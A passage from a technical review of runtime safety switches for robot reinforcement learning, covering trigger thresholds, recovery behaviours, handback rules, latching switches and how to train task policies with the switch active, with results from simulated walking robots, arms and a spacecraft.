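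The chosen threshold needs to be tested again in fresh runs to remove the bias introduced by choosing the best of several results. If five thresholds all have a true violation rate of exactly 2% and the designer tests each in 149 runs, the chance that at least one has no violations is 22%, well above the 5% error rate the test was supposed to have.

These calculations assume that the runs are independent, but thousands of episodes from one training run are not, because they all depend on how that policy developed. Daneshmand and colleagues trained Go1, a simulated four-legged robot, ten times with the same trigger settings but different random seeds, and the number of falls ranged from 523 to 6,916. If the designer retrains the policy for each threshold in the sweep, they have to repeat the training several times at each one.

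### A sweep on simulated walking robots

Daneshmand and colleagues also ran a threshold sweep in their work on SafeExplorer. Their risk score is a hand-designed distance rather than the output of a learned critic. It measures how far the robot's height and tilt are from upright standing. The recovery policy takes over when this distance exceeds a chosen radius, which serves as the threshold, so a smaller radius means more interventions.

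They trained the recovery policy beforehand and kept it fixed. For the sweep, they held the radius constant at 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a maximum chosen for each robot, and trained ten new task policies at each setting. The table gives the average reward at the end of training and the average number of falls over the whole of it:

| Radius | Ant reward | Ant falls | Go1 reward | Go1 falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
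| 25% | 990 | 4 | 2,852 | 2,010 |
| 50% | 1,322 | 8,233 | 5,409 | 390 |
| 75% | 724 | 17,854 | 5,558 | 813 |
| 100% | 469 | 25,700 | 5,817 | 1,466 |

Elsewhere in the paper, Daneshmand and colleagues count a reward of 2,250 as success on Ant and 4,500 on Go1. No fixed radius reached 2,250 on Ant. The smallest radius almost eliminated falls, but Daneshmand and colleagues call the resulting policy useless. Ant earns one point per step for staying healthy, and an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so the policy's reward of 990 suggests that the robot mostly stood still. The larger radii led to between 8,200 and 25,700 falls, and their rewards were still far below 2,250.

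None of the tested fixed radii therefore made Ant both safe and useful. The same trigger and recovery policy may still work with a radius that changes. When the radius grew gradually during training, Ant reached a reward of 2,698 with 866 falls.

On Go1, three of the four radii reached the success level, so the choice depends on how many falls the designer accepts. Go1 trained for 16 million steps, or at least 16,000 episodes. Based on 16,000 episodes, the robot fell in about 2.4% of episodes at the 50% radius (390 falls), 5% at 75% (813 falls) and 9% at 100% (1,466 falls). At those rates, a 2% limit on falls during training would rule out all three radii, a 3% limit would allow only the 50% radius, and a 10% limit would allow all three. These rates are averages over all of training, so they don't show how often the finished policies fall.

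At the smallest Go1 radius, the robot was neither safe nor useful. Its reward was well below the success level, and it had five times as many falls as at the next radius up. The cause is unclear from the sweep. More interventions may have given the recovery policy more chances to fail, or a robot confined so close to upright standing may never have learned a stable gait. Because the strictest setting was not the safest, a designer has to test low thresholds instead of assuming that they meet the violation limit.

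A third robot, HalfCheetah, shows why it is useful to log the intervention rate. At the widest radius, the recovery policy did not take over in any of the ten training runs. The 3,746 falls at that setting therefore happened without a working switch, although the results table lists the setting alongside the other radii.

The sweep is good evidence that changing the trigger setting can take a robot from unsafe to useless, with no usable setting in between. It is weaker evidence about which thresholds would keep a robot both safe and useful with a learned safety critic, because a critic's score for a given state changes as it learns, while a hand-set distance gives that state the same score throughout training.

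### When the threshold also restricts the correction

Risk-Triggered Search is a safety filter that corrects plans instead of handing over to a separate recovery policy. Its controller proposes a multi-step plan from the current camera image and a goal image. A pretrained world model predicts the plan's results, and a small network scores the risk of each stage. If any stage's risk exceeds the threshold, the filter searches for a similar plan whose stages all stay below it. If it finds none, the robot either does nothing or follows the candidate with the lowest estimated risk, depending on its configuration.

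Lowering the threshold triggers more searches and disqualifies more of the plans they find. A risk score that overestimates danger can leave the robot with no acceptable plan even when several safe ones exist. If the fallback is to do nothing, the run may then time out.

Deng and colleagues tested the method on PushT, a simulated task in which a tool pushes an object to a target. The tool has to touch the object, but neither may enter a hazard zone or leave the workspace. Recalibrating the risk score reportedly had these effects:

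| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards detected | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| False rejections | 3 of 246 | 18 of 246 |
| Safe timeouts | 6.51% | 9.90% |

The recalibration allowed a filter that had detected none of the hazards to detect some of them, but it also raised the false rejection rate from about 1% to 7%. Safe timeouts, which are runs that end without a violation and without reaching the goal, rose by only 3.4 percentage points, possibly because the search often found another plan that still finished the task.

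Five hazards are too few to measure the improvement in detection, because detecting 3 of 5 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 15% to 95%. The effect on false rejections is better established, because there were 246 chances to observe one. To decide whether to keep the recalibrated filter, a designer would need many more hazardous cases and the violation rate at both settings.

### Ranking settings with a single number

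Thananjeyan and colleagues compare methods by the ratio of successes to violations, adding 1 to both counts to avoid dividing by zero:

$$
\text{ratio} = \frac{\text{successes} + 1}{\text{violations} + 1}.
$$

Suppose one robot completes 100 of 1,000 attempts with 1 violation, and another completes 900 with 30 violations. Adding one to each count gives the first robot a success-to-violation ratio of 101/2, or 50.5, and the second a ratio of 901/31, or about 29. The first robot scores higher even though it fails to finish nine attempts out of ten. If the limits are at most 2% violations and at least 80% success, neither robot is acceptable, but the ratio doesn't show this.

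Used to choose a threshold in the constructed example, the ratio would select one outside the region:

| Threshold | Successes | Violations | Ratio | In the usable region? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 350 | 2 | 117 | No |
| 0.2 | 680 | 6 | 97 | No |
| 0.3 | 830 | 11 | 69 | Yes |
| 0.4 | 880 | 18 | 46 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 900 | 40 | 22 | No |

The threshold with the fewest successes has the highest ratio of successes to violations. When violations are rare, a few more make a large difference, and an increase from 2 to 6 lowers the ratio even if the number of successes doubles.

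The ratio also depends on the length of the experiment. A robot with no violations scores 101 after 100 successes and 1,001 after 1,000, without becoming any safer. A first violation at either point halves the score. Thananjeyan and colleagues' graphs therefore have a sawtooth pattern, with a sudden drop after each violation.

The Recovery RL paper tuned all its methods to maximize the ratio of successes to violations, so the thresholds it chose favor few violations. It also tuned the discount factor and threshold on Recovery RL first, then reused those values for the competing methods with a safety critic, which may have given Recovery RL an advantage. Its supplementary graphs plot successes and violations separately, which is more useful to a designer who has to meet a limit on each.

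The share of runs that reach the goal without a violation, which Deng and colleagues call the *safe arrival rate*, avoids some of these problems. It doesn't grow with the length of the experiment, and a robot that never finishes scores 0. But a harmless timeout lowers the rate as much as a violation does. On the jointed-arm task, Risk-Triggered Search and a comparison method that switches between task and recovery modes had nearly equal safe arrival rates, 50.2% and 50.5%, but their violation rates were 37.8% and 22.0%.

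### Testing how much the threshold matters

A designer also needs to know how quickly performance changes around the chosen threshold. If a small change in the threshold makes the robot unsafe or no longer useful, ordinary wear or a slightly different camera position may do the same.

Thananjeyan and colleagues trained Recovery RL with several thresholds and discount factors on their simulated block task, averaging ten runs for each setting. For a fixed discount factor, the robot had relatively few violations and kept its task performance over a range of thresholds. The competing methods, which penalize risk or violations during learning, were more sensitive to the size of the penalty. The researchers plotted successes and violations separately, which supports the conclusion better than the ratio could.

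But it covers only one task, and another block task gave a very different result. In the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues described earlier, lowering a discounted-risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 raised the share of unfinished runs from 4% to 70%. The width of the usable region evidently depends on the task, the critic and the recovery policy, so designers have to measure it for their own robot.

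Shithil and Liu selected their thresholds on recorded runs, by looking for the pair that best separated safe from unsafe actions without accepting or rejecting nearly everything. They then changed both thresholds by 20% in either direction and measured how often the robot succeeded:

| Task | Risk threshold | Uncertainty threshold | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 0.44 | 0.56 | Less than 8% |
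| Nut | 0.61 | 0.64 | Less than 9% |
| USB | 0.65 | 0.45 | Less than 5% |

For the USB task, this varies the risk threshold between 0.52 and 0.78. Shithil and Liu conclude that the method does not need a precisely chosen threshold.

That conclusion is sound for task success, but the test includes no figures for unsafe events, which can rise sharply while success barely changes. In the constructed example, raising the threshold from 0.4 to 0.5 changes the success rate by only 2 percentage points but more than doubles the violation rate, from 1.8% to 4.0%. A robot could therefore pass Shithil and Liu's test even after leaving the usable region.

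Even the change in success may matter. At the original thresholds, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts on the block task and 83% on the USB task. If the region requires at least 80% success, a drop close to the stated maximum would put both tasks outside it. The test also moved both thresholds together, so it doesn't show what happens when one is too high and the other too low.

### Reporting the whole trade-off

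A *trade-off curve* plots the violation rate against the success rate for every tested threshold. A designer can mark the highest acceptable violation rate and the lowest acceptable success rate on the graph and see which thresholds meet both limits. Another designer with stricter limits can use the same curve without repeating the experiment. The curve is most useful when it includes the results for never triggering and always triggering, and when each point is labeled with its threshold and shows its uncertainty.

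Curves also make comparisons between switches fairer. In the USB task, Shithil and Liu's full switch had 15 unsafe events per training session and a final success rate of 83%. When the critic triggered on risk alone, there were 32 unsafe events per session and the final success rate was 66%. But Shithil and Liu report each version at only one setting. The risk-only version might have come closer to the full switch with a different threshold, and plotting a full curve for each would show whether it could.

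The better method can depend on what reward the designer counts as success. Daneshmand and colleagues counted how many falls each method had before it first reached a given reward and stayed there, using seven reward levels per robot. At the lowest level on HalfCheetah, a method that penalizes falls during learning, with no recovery policy, reached the target in all ten training runs with about one fall. SafeExplorer reached it in nine, with about eight falls. At reward levels of 2,850 and above, no method had both more successful runs and fewer falls than SafeExplorer.

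## Choosing the recovery behaviour and when to hand control back

A trigger that keeps the robot both safe and useful with one recovery behaviour may fail to do so with another.

*Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* measures this effect by changing only the robot's response to an alarm. A simulated arm carries a grocery carton, treated as a conductor, past a battery module with two exposed terminals. A conductor can short-circuit the battery when it is close to both terminals at once, so the study counts a hazard event whenever the carton comes within 20 mm of both. At each step, the filter predicts the carton's path for the next three steps and triggers if the carton would come within a set margin of both terminals. A wider margin makes it trigger earlier, as a lower threshold does. With the margin fixed at 20 mm, 192 runs per response gave these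 results:

| Response to an alarm | Task success | Runs with a hazard event | Intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 44.8% | 26.9% | – |
| Hold still | 14.6% | 3.6% | 20.6% |
| Retreat | 42.7% | 1.6% | 2.0% |
| Smallest sufficient correction | 46.9% | 14.1% | 1.7% |
| First acceptable candidate | 50.0% | 21.9% | 3.5% |

Holding cancels the commanded movement. Retreating moves the carton in the permitted direction that gains the most clearance. The last two responses correct the task policy's command but stay close to it.

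Suppose a designer accepts hazard events in at most 5% of runs and needs the robot to succeed in at least 40% of runs. With this trigger, only retreating meets both limits. Holding still meets the hazard limit but loses two-thirds of the successes, and both corrections leave too many hazards.

The success column includes runs that finished despite a hazard event. Even if every hazard event under retreat occurred in a successful run, at least 41.1% of runs would have been both successful and free of hazard events. The same calculation gives a minimum of only 28.1% for the filter that takes the first acceptable candidate, so its higher success rate doesn't make it the better choice.

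Holding does not always hurt task performance this much. With a second task policy that carried a bowl, and a rule that triggered near either terminal, holding and retreating both gave 56.2% success. Hazard events occurred in 9.4% of runs with holding, the same as with no filter, and in 6.2% with retreating. The filter intervened on under 4% of steps in both cases, so a bad response could waste less task time.

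### Comparing triggers over their whole range of margins

The battery study also compared three trigger rules, all with retreat as the response. The first triggers when the carton is near both terminals, and the second when it is near either. The third combines them, triggering when the carton is within a wide margin of both terminals or a narrower margin of either.

With a 5 mm margin, the rule for both terminals left hazard events in 31.2% of runs and the rule for either terminal in 8.0%. That looks like a large advantage for the second rule, but it disappears when each rule has a suitable margin:

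| Trigger rule | Margin | Task success | Runs with a hazard event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near both terminals | 20 mm | 42.7% | 1.6% |
| Near either terminal | 10 mm | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Combined | 20 mm and 10 mm | 43.2% | 1.0% |

A carton that ends up near both terminals first comes near one of them, so a wide enough margin around each terminal catches the same dangerous runs. The three rules gave nearly the same trade-off between success and hazard across the whole range of margins. Success rates in the table differ by less than 2 percentage points between the rules, while changing the response from retreating to holding lowered success by 28 to 30 points.

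Testing too few margins can also make one rule look better than it is. With the terminals closer together, the combined rule first appeared to have a 2.4-point advantage in task success, because the study had tried the rule for either terminal at only 5 and 10 mm. After the study added margins in between, the difference was 1.6 points and could easily have been due to chance.

The choice of trigger rule matters more when the recovery behaviour takes more time away from the task. On another set of layouts, with a 40 mm margin, the rule for either terminal would have triggered on 41.9% of the unfiltered policy's steps, compared with 3.7% for the rule for both. A robot that holds still loses task time at every needless trigger, so it can tolerate far fewer of them than one that backs away briefly and continues.

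### Full switching and small corrections

The smallest-correction filter keeps track of the *slack*, the clearance left before the trigger condition is met. It replaces the commanded movement with the closest one it can find that preserves enough of that slack:

$$
\text{slack after the action} \ge (1-\alpha) \times \text{slack now}.
$$

The setting $\alpha$ limits the fraction of the remaining slack that one action may use. At $\alpha = 0.5$, a carton with 8 mm of slack may advance until it has 4 mm, then 2 mm, then 1 mm. In the calculation it never crosses the boundary, but it spends many steps just short of it, where a small prediction error is enough to cause a hazard event. Such an error can occur if the carton rotates, because the filter's prediction assumes that it doesn't.

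The effect of changing $\alpha$ supports this explanation. When the study raised $\alpha$ from 0.5 to 0.9 under the combined rule, allowing the carton to use up 90% of the slack in one step, hazard events rose from 10.9% to 17.7% of runs.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to corrections, though. The rule for both terminals had a 20 mm margin, and hazard events also began at 20 mm, so a correction that stopped at the boundary had no distance to spare. The study varied the margin when it compared trigger rules but fixed it when it compared responses. A correction with a wider margin might have performed much better.

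A later test is consistent with this. The study placed the battery module at random and used the combined rule with margins of 30 mm and 10 mm:

| Response | Task success | Runs with a hazard event |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 75.5% | 11.5% |
| Hold still | 54.2% | 2.1% |
| Retreat | 70.3% | 0.5% |
| First acceptable candidate | 74.5% | 2.6% |

The correction removed about three-quarters of the hazard events here, compared with about 40% in the original layout under the combined rule. The wider margin may not be the only reason, because the layouts also changed. A designer who accepts hazard events in 5% of runs might reasonably choose the correction for its higher success rate in this test, while one with a 1% limit would choose retreat.

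All of these results come from simulation, with a filter that is given the exact position of the load. They are good evidence that the response matters, but the best response on a physical robot may be different.

### How often recovery saves a robot that is about to fail

Catching a robot that is already falling is harder than retreating from a battery. The robot's state when the switch triggers is called the handover state, and it is doomed if the task policy would fail from there. For falls, the designer can measure the *catch rate*, the share of doomed handover states from which the recovery policy brings the robot back to safety.

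Daneshmand and colleagues measured catch rates for Walker2D, a simulated two-legged walker that falls quickly. They let the robot walk without help and saved 200 states at each trigger distance, each recorded as the robot first crossed that distance. The robot fell from 88–97% of these states within about 15 to 20 steps when left alone. They then restarted the robot from each state with a candidate recovery policy and counted how often the policy returned it to the safe region before it fell. The test doesn't require training the task policy.

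Their best recovery policy had a catch rate of 97%. They used it to train new task policies for 8 million steps at several trigger settings. As in their fixed-radius sweep, recovery took over when the robot was too far from upright standing, but here the radius grew during training towards the setting shown:

| Distance measure | Radius setting | Training falls | Training reward | Late-training steps in recovery |
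|---|---|---|---|---|
| No switch | – | 37,954 | 848 | 0% |
| Original | 1 | 33,003 | 433 | 1.1% |
| Original | 2 | 35,477 | 672 | 0% |
| Original | 4 | 33,182 | 811 | 0% |
| Original | 8 | 33,840 | 961 | 0% |
| Rescaled | 0.2 | 9,634 | 636 | 27.3% |
| Rescaled | 0.4 | 17,722 | 333 | 20.0% |
| Rescaled | 0.8 | 29,984 | 283 | 10.5% |

With the original distance measure, an excellent recovery policy prevented few falls because the switch rarely activated it. That measure combines the robot's loss of height with its tilt, without adjusting for their different ranges. A robot that collapses straight down reaches a distance of only about 0.55 before it counts as fallen, so a switch with a radius of 1 never triggers. In the runs with this measure, including some with a weaker recovery policy, 61% of falls happened in episodes where the switch never triggered.

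Daneshmand and colleagues then divided each component by the amount that causes a fall. With $z$ for the height of the body and $\theta$ for its tilt, the rescaled distance is

$$
D' = \sqrt{\left(\frac{z - 1.25}{0.55}\right)^2 + \left(\frac{\theta}{2.0}\right)^2},
$$

which reaches about 1 at a fall whether the robot collapses or tips over. At the tightest setting, the robot fell about a quarter as often as without a switch and earned 25% less reward. Loosening this trigger made both results worse, so there was no reason to accept more falls in the hope of a better task policy.

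The next experiment kept the tightest rescaled trigger and changed only the recovery policy. With a recovery policy that had a 72% catch rate, the robot fell 120,080 times during training and earned a reward of 29. With one that had a 58% catch rate, it fell 115,608 times and earned 30. Both results are far worse than training with no switch.

A 72% catch rate is less useful when the robot needs catching repeatedly. If the robot would fall after every handover without the recovery behaviour, and each recovery succeeds independently with probability $c$, the robot falls after an average of $1/(1-c)$ handovers. That is about 33 handovers at a catch rate of 97%, 3.6 at 72% and 2.4 at 58%.

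This explains only part of the damage, because it doesn't account for the robot falling more often than it did without a switch. With the 72% policy, the robot fell about once every 67 steps, compared with once every 211 steps without a switch. This may be because a poor recovery policy ended most episodes before the task policy could learn to walk.

The catch rate predicted these results, but the reward each recovery policy had earned in its own training did not. Testing 200 states gives only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the measured rate is 97%, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 94% to 99%, which corresponds to one fall in every 16 to 71 handovers, approximately. The designer needs a larger test if the robot triggers recovery often.

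### Violations while recovery is in control

In most of the Recovery RL tasks, the recovery policy was already active when violations occurred. Thananjeyan and colleagues conclude that the system predicted these violations but could not prevent them.

To find out whether failures come from late alarms or a weak recovery policy, a designer can measure how often the policy prevents a failure at several trigger distances. If that rate rises when the switch triggers earlier, the alarm was probably too late and the designer should lower the threshold. If the rate stays low at every distance, the recovery policy needs improvement, and lowering the threshold would only trigger it more often.

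Thananjeyan and colleagues compared two ways of building the recovery policy. The *model-free* version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest risk score in the current state. The *model-based* version learns to predict the robot's motion, simulates many possible sequences of actions, and looks for the sequence that minimizes the total risk over the next $H$ steps:

$$
\sum_{i=0}^{H} Q_{\text{risk}}(\hat{s}_{t+i}, a_{t+i}),
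$$

where $\hat{s}_{t+i}$ is a predicted state. In the navigation tasks, both versions outperformed the earlier methods in the ratio of successes to violations. In the two block-lifting tasks, the model-based version again did much better than those methods, but the model-free version did not perform nearly as well.

They suggest that the model-based version copes better with errors in the critic. Both versions choose their actions using the same risk score that triggers them, so if the critic gives a dangerous state a low score, the switch may not trigger near that state, and a recovery policy that is already running may steer the robot into it. Adding up the scores over several predicted states reduces the effect of a single wrong score. A recovery controller that doesn't use the critic, such as the fixed script that backs an arm away in Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues' restarts, avoids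 this shared error.

Another way to reduce late alarms is to choose the recovery behaviour first and derive the trigger from it. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) certifies in advance the states from which a recovery mode will succeed. The robot's normal behaviour then continues unfiltered as long as the robot can still reach one of those states. Only the recovery mode needs an accurate model, which is easier to obtain for a simple controller than for a learned task policy. If that model is inaccurate, the guarantee may not hold.

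### When stopping is not safe

A robot arm can usually stop in mid-air and stay where it is, but a walking robot may fall if it stops in mid-stride. Its body is moving and may not be above its feet, so it can tip over if its joints lock.

A simple model of walking treats the robot as a single mass at a constant height $h$ on a weightless leg. To come to rest, a robot moving at speed $v$ has to put its foot ahead of its centre of mass by

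$$
x = v\sqrt{\frac{h}{g}},
$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. For a robot with its body 0.3 m above the ground, this is 17 cm at 1 m/s and 52 cm at 3 m/s. A leg of that length can't reach 52 cm ahead, so the faster robot has to slow down over several steps. Its recovery policy must know how to keep walking.

Stopping can also be unsafe because of where the robot stops. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a simulated drone lands if its vision fails, but it has to cross an area where landing is dangerous, such as a busy road. It can land safely only on either side, so the planner ensures that it can always reach a safe landing area, even before any fault occurs. As the drone crosses, it first keeps the landing area on the right within reach, then slows down, and commits to the one on the left only after finding a path to it. The choice of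 recovery behaviour restricts what the robot may do even while recovery is inactive.

Recovery also has to leave the robot in a state where the task can continue. A task policy that has only run from an upright stance may fall again if it takes over from a crouch with the legs spread. In *Agile But Safe* (2024), He, Zhang and colleagues trained a recovery policy for a four-legged robot that runs among obstacles. They trained it to finish in a posture from which the running policy can resume.

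As with the catch rate, the designer can test whether the task policy is able to resume after recovery by starting it from states in which recovery ended and counting how often it continues without another alarm. A recovery policy that prevented every fall but always left the robot in a posture from which the task policy couldn't continue would have a perfect catch rate, but the robot would never complete a task after an alarm.

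### Repeated switching at the boundary

The Recovery RL rule does not take earlier steps into account. It returns control to the task policy (a *handback*) as soon as the proposed action's score is no longer above the trigger threshold. This can happen after a single recovery step, when the robot has barely moved away from the danger.

Suppose the USB plug moves 4 mm per step, the switch triggers at 12 mm from the keep-out region, and the plug can reverse immediately. The task policy moves the plug from 16 mm to 12 mm, recovery moves it back to 16 mm, and the cycle repeats. Over the arm's 120 steps, the switch triggers 60 times and no violation occurs, but the robot never inserts the plug.

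A common remedy is to use a lower threshold for leaving recovery than for entering it. If $\varepsilon_{\text{in}}$ is the trigger threshold and $\varepsilon_{\text{out}}$ the exit threshold, with $\varepsilon_{\text{out}} < \varepsilon_{\text{in}}$, the controller at step $t$ is

$$
m_t = \begin{cases} \text{recovery} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}} > \varepsilon_{\text{in}} \\ \text{task} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}} < \varepsilon_{\text{out}} \\ m_{t-1} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}
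$$

Between the two thresholds, whichever policy is in control stays in control. Suppose the exit threshold corresponds to a distance of 28 mm. Recovery now takes four steps to move the plug from 12 mm to 28 mm, and the task policy takes four steps to bring it back. The switch triggers 15 times per attempt instead of 60, which puts less strain on the motors. However, the intervention rate is still 50%, and the plug still never reaches the slot, because separate thresholds don't change where the task policy tries to move it.

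A *minimum recovery time* has a similar effect. It keeps the recovery policy in control for a fixed number of steps after each alarm, whatever the score. This also protects against a score that flickers because of sensor noise. But every false alarm uses up at least that many steps. With a minimum of ten steps, three false alarms would take up a quarter of the USB arm's attempt. A fixed time can also be too short after a serious disturbance or too long near a second obstacle, where continuing to back away may be dangerous.

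A strict exit condition creates a form of over-triggering in which the robot may remain in recovery long after the task policy could have continued safely. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that precomputed switching conditions are quick to check but become conservative when the certificates behind them are restrictive.

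### Looking ahead before handing back

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, make the handback depend on what the task policy would do next. Their switch for a four-legged robot works as follows:

1. Hand control to the recovery policy when the robot enters a set of states close to a fall.
2. While recovery is active, use an approximate model of the robot to predict the next $w$ steps with the task policy in control.
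3. Hand control back if none of the predicted states would trigger recovery again. Otherwise, continue recovery and repeat the prediction at the next step.

The switch runs this test only during recovery, so the task policy can still work close to the boundary as long as it doesn't cross it.

For the plug, suppose the test looks three steps ahead. If the task policy always heads straight for the keep-out region, the test passes at 28 mm, the same distance as the exit threshold above. It fails at 24 mm because three steps would bring the plug to 12 mm. But if the task policy would turn towards the slot from 16 mm, the test passes after one recovery step, whereas the fixed threshold keeps recovery active until 28 mm. The test therefore saves time when the task policy has a safe way to continue.

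Yang and colleagues also considered a more thorough test that searches for the fewest recovery steps after which the task policy could continue without another trigger. They chose the simpler test because the search may take too long on a robot's onboard computer.

On four simulated walking tasks, the system had an average of 48.6% fewer falls than the comparison methods, with equal or better rewards. The physical robot fell fewer than five times in 115 minutes. Because the complete system differs from Recovery RL in both its trigger and its handback, these results don't show how many falls the look-ahead test prevented.

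The test also depends on the model's accuracy. The switch hands control back too early if the model overestimates how well the task policy keeps the robot balanced, and too late if the model underestimates it. A longer look-ahead prevents quick returns to recovery but lets prediction errors accumulate over more steps.

### Deadlock

In a *deadlock*, unlike in repeated switching, the robot stays in one place while the switch blocks the same action again and again. This happens easily when the switch responds by holding the robot still. The state doesn't change, so a task policy that always gives the same action for the same state proposes the blocked action again.

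The intervention rates in the battery study fit this explanation. With the same trigger rule and margin, the filter intervened on 20.6% of steps when the arm held still and on 2.0% when it retreated. Holding left the carton where the alarm had occurred, so the next command was likely to trigger another alarm. Retreating gave the task policy a different view and starting point, and the robot succeeded almost as often as with no filter.

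Retreat doesn't always break a deadlock, because a policy that takes the same route each time will return to the same place, as the plug did. The system can detect this by counting repeated alarms in nearly the same state. After a set number, it can move the robot further away, have the task policy generate a different plan, or call a person. Training the task policy to avoid triggering the switch can also prevent some deadlocks.

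### Switches that never hand back

A *latching* switch avoids repeated switching by never returning control to the main controller. *Monitor-Based Runtime Assurance for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019) describes one such design. At every step, the switch simulates the main controller's planned commands and stores a sequence that would bring the system back to a safe set of states. If the main controller can no longer supply such a sequence, the switch treats that controller as faulty, applies the stored sequence, and then runs the backup controller permanently.

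A latching switch, which never hands control back by itself, makes safety easier to prove because there are no later handbacks to analyse. It also makes sense when an alarm means that something has broken and a person should inspect the robot anyway. However, a single false alarm ends the task. Shithil and Liu's critic raised a false alarm in 14% of safe runs on the USB task under familiar conditions. A latching switch with that rate would stop about one in seven otherwise safe runs, and someone would have to restart the robot each time. If the switch could hand control back, the same alarm might delay the task by only a second or two.

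Latching is especially harmful when the task controller needs time to adapt. Shojaei (2026), in *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, studied a simulated spacecraft with a learned controller that detects and adjusts to actuator faults. Within the range of faults used in training, the controller recovered from 97.8% of cases where an actuator pushed in the wrong direction, while a conventional controller that ignored the fault recovered from none. But a shield that latched into a safe holding mode could suppress the learned controller, because a spacecraft whose controller is still identifying which way an actuator pushes can look much like one that is out of control.

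Shojaei's solution is a *recovery deadline*, which gives the controller time to adapt but lets the shield catch one that fails to recover. The deadline comes from *split conformal prediction*, which sets limits from recorded examples without assuming a particular probability distribution. Suppose an engineer has recorded 99 successful recoveries and sorts them by duration. If the 95th shortest took 40 seconds, the engineer sets the deadline at 40 seconds. Another successful recovery under the same conditions then has at most a 5% chance of taking longer.

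With the certificate and a shield that allowed for adaptation, the controller remained 94.5% autonomous, and the shield still caught cases in which the controller did not recover. A deadline limits only how long the shield waits, so the shield needs a separate trigger if the spacecraft could hit something within those 40 seconds.

The deadline also depends on new faults resembling the recorded ones. For faults outside the training range, a retrained version of Shojaei's controller succeeded only 57–67% of the time. A deadline based on easier faults could cut off recoveries that would have succeeded with more time, and the deadline's 5% limit would no longer apply.

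## Training the task policy with the switch active

A designer can add the switch after training the task policy or keep it on during training. Keeping it on prevents damage and lets episodes run longer, since a violation would end them. But it also prevents the policy from experiencing the consequences of bad actions. If recovery turns the USB plug back every time it moves toward the motherboard, the training data contains no collisions, and the task policy may never learn to steer away by itself.

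The switch also limits where the robot can practise. If the switch triggers 12 mm from the keep-out region and the slot is 10 mm from that region, the plug never reaches the slot, and the policy cannot learn to insert it, however long training lasts.

### Which action gets the credit

Suppose the plug is 12 mm from the keep-out region and the task policy proposes moving 4 mm closer. The switch triggers, and recovery moves the plug back to 16 mm. The learning program can record this step in several ways:

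| Action recorded | What the policy can learn |
|---|---|
| The recovery policy's action, 4 mm back | Moving back leads to 16 mm |
| The task policy's proposal, 4 mm forward | Proposing to move forward leads to 16 mm |
| None | Nothing about the choice made at this step |

Recording the recovery action is physically accurate, but it gives the task policy no information about its own proposal. Thananjeyan and colleagues point out that the policy may then keep proposing the same unsafe action, so they *relabel* the step by recording the proposal with the outcome that recovery produced. Although this record misdescribes the plug's motion, it correctly describes the plug and switch together, which is what matters because the switch is part of the task policy's environment. In that environment, proposing to move forward at 12 mm leads to 16 mm.

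The safety critic still learns from the executed action, because it has to predict what each action would physically do. The program therefore stores every step twice, once for the task policy and once for the critic and recovery policy.

Relabelling gives the task policy a reason to avoid alarms even if the reward has no term for them. Moving back and then forward again delays success by two steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, that delay lowers the value of success by about 2%, so a route that triggers no alarm is slightly better. The incentive is weak, and it disappears if the program records only the recovery action.

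Without relabelling, Recovery RL rarely completed the simulated block task. This is strong evidence that the choice of recorded action matters, although the test covers only one task.

Relabelled records can become outdated. The critic and recovery policy keep learning, so the switch may later permit a proposed action it once blocked. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the usual theory of reinforcement learning applies to their task policy only if the critic and recovery policy stop changing after pretraining.

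### Why on-policy learning needs a different rule

Recovery RL trains its task policy with an *off-policy* algorithm, which can learn the value of an action from old records, no matter which controller produced them. An *on-policy* algorithm learns only from the current policy's own behaviour. PPO (proximal policy optimization), the best-known example, makes an action more likely if it led to a better return than expected and less likely if it led to a worse one. This calculation is valid only if the policy being trained chose the recorded actions.

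The task policy's update is biased if it credits the action that recovery executed. Suppose that in some state the policy would go left or right with equal probability, but recovery is in control and always goes right. Every good outcome then makes the policy more likely to go right, even if left would have been better. A bad outcome makes it more likely to go left, although the policy never chose to go right.

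Daneshmand and colleagues argue that relabelling also biases on-policy updates. In SafeExplorer, recovery takes over whenever the robot leaves a region around upright standing, whatever the task policy proposes. Relabelling therefore attributes the outcome to a discarded proposal that did not affect it. In the left-right example, half of the proposals would be left and half right, all with the same average outcome, so their effects on the policy would cancel over many steps. By this calculation, relabelling mainly adds noise. The cancellation may not be exact, because PPO reuses each batch of data several times and limits the size of each change.

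SafeExplorer avoids the problem by leaving recovery steps out of the policy update. Write $\pi_\theta$ for the task policy with parameters $\theta$, $\mathcal{R}$ for the safe region and $G$ for the total return of a run. The *masked gradient*, the direction in which to change the parameters, is

$$
\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\, G \sum_{t} \mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big].
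$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[s_t \in \mathcal{R}]$ is 1 while the task policy is in control and 0 during recovery. The outcome of recovery still counts towards $G$. If a step inside the region leads to a recovery that ends in a fall, the low return makes the policy less likely to repeat that step.

Daneshmand and colleagues prove that this gradient is unbiased for the return of the combined system, because changing $\theta$ does not change how the recovery policy acts. The proof requires a trigger that depends only on the state. Recovery RL's trigger also depends on the proposed action, so a blocked proposal causes the recovery that follows, and relabelling correctly credits the proposal with the result. Designers should therefore match the rule for recording actions to the trigger.

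Masking alone does not teach the task policy how to act outside the region. SafeExplorer adds a term that makes the policy imitate actions only from recoveries that returned the robot to the region. It also values the states where recovery begins using the outcome of the actual recovery, instead of the learned estimate PPO normally uses. If the robot returns to the region after $k$ steps, the value is $\gamma^k$ times the estimated value of the state it returned to. If the robot falls, the value is a discounted penalty.

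### SafeExplorer's results

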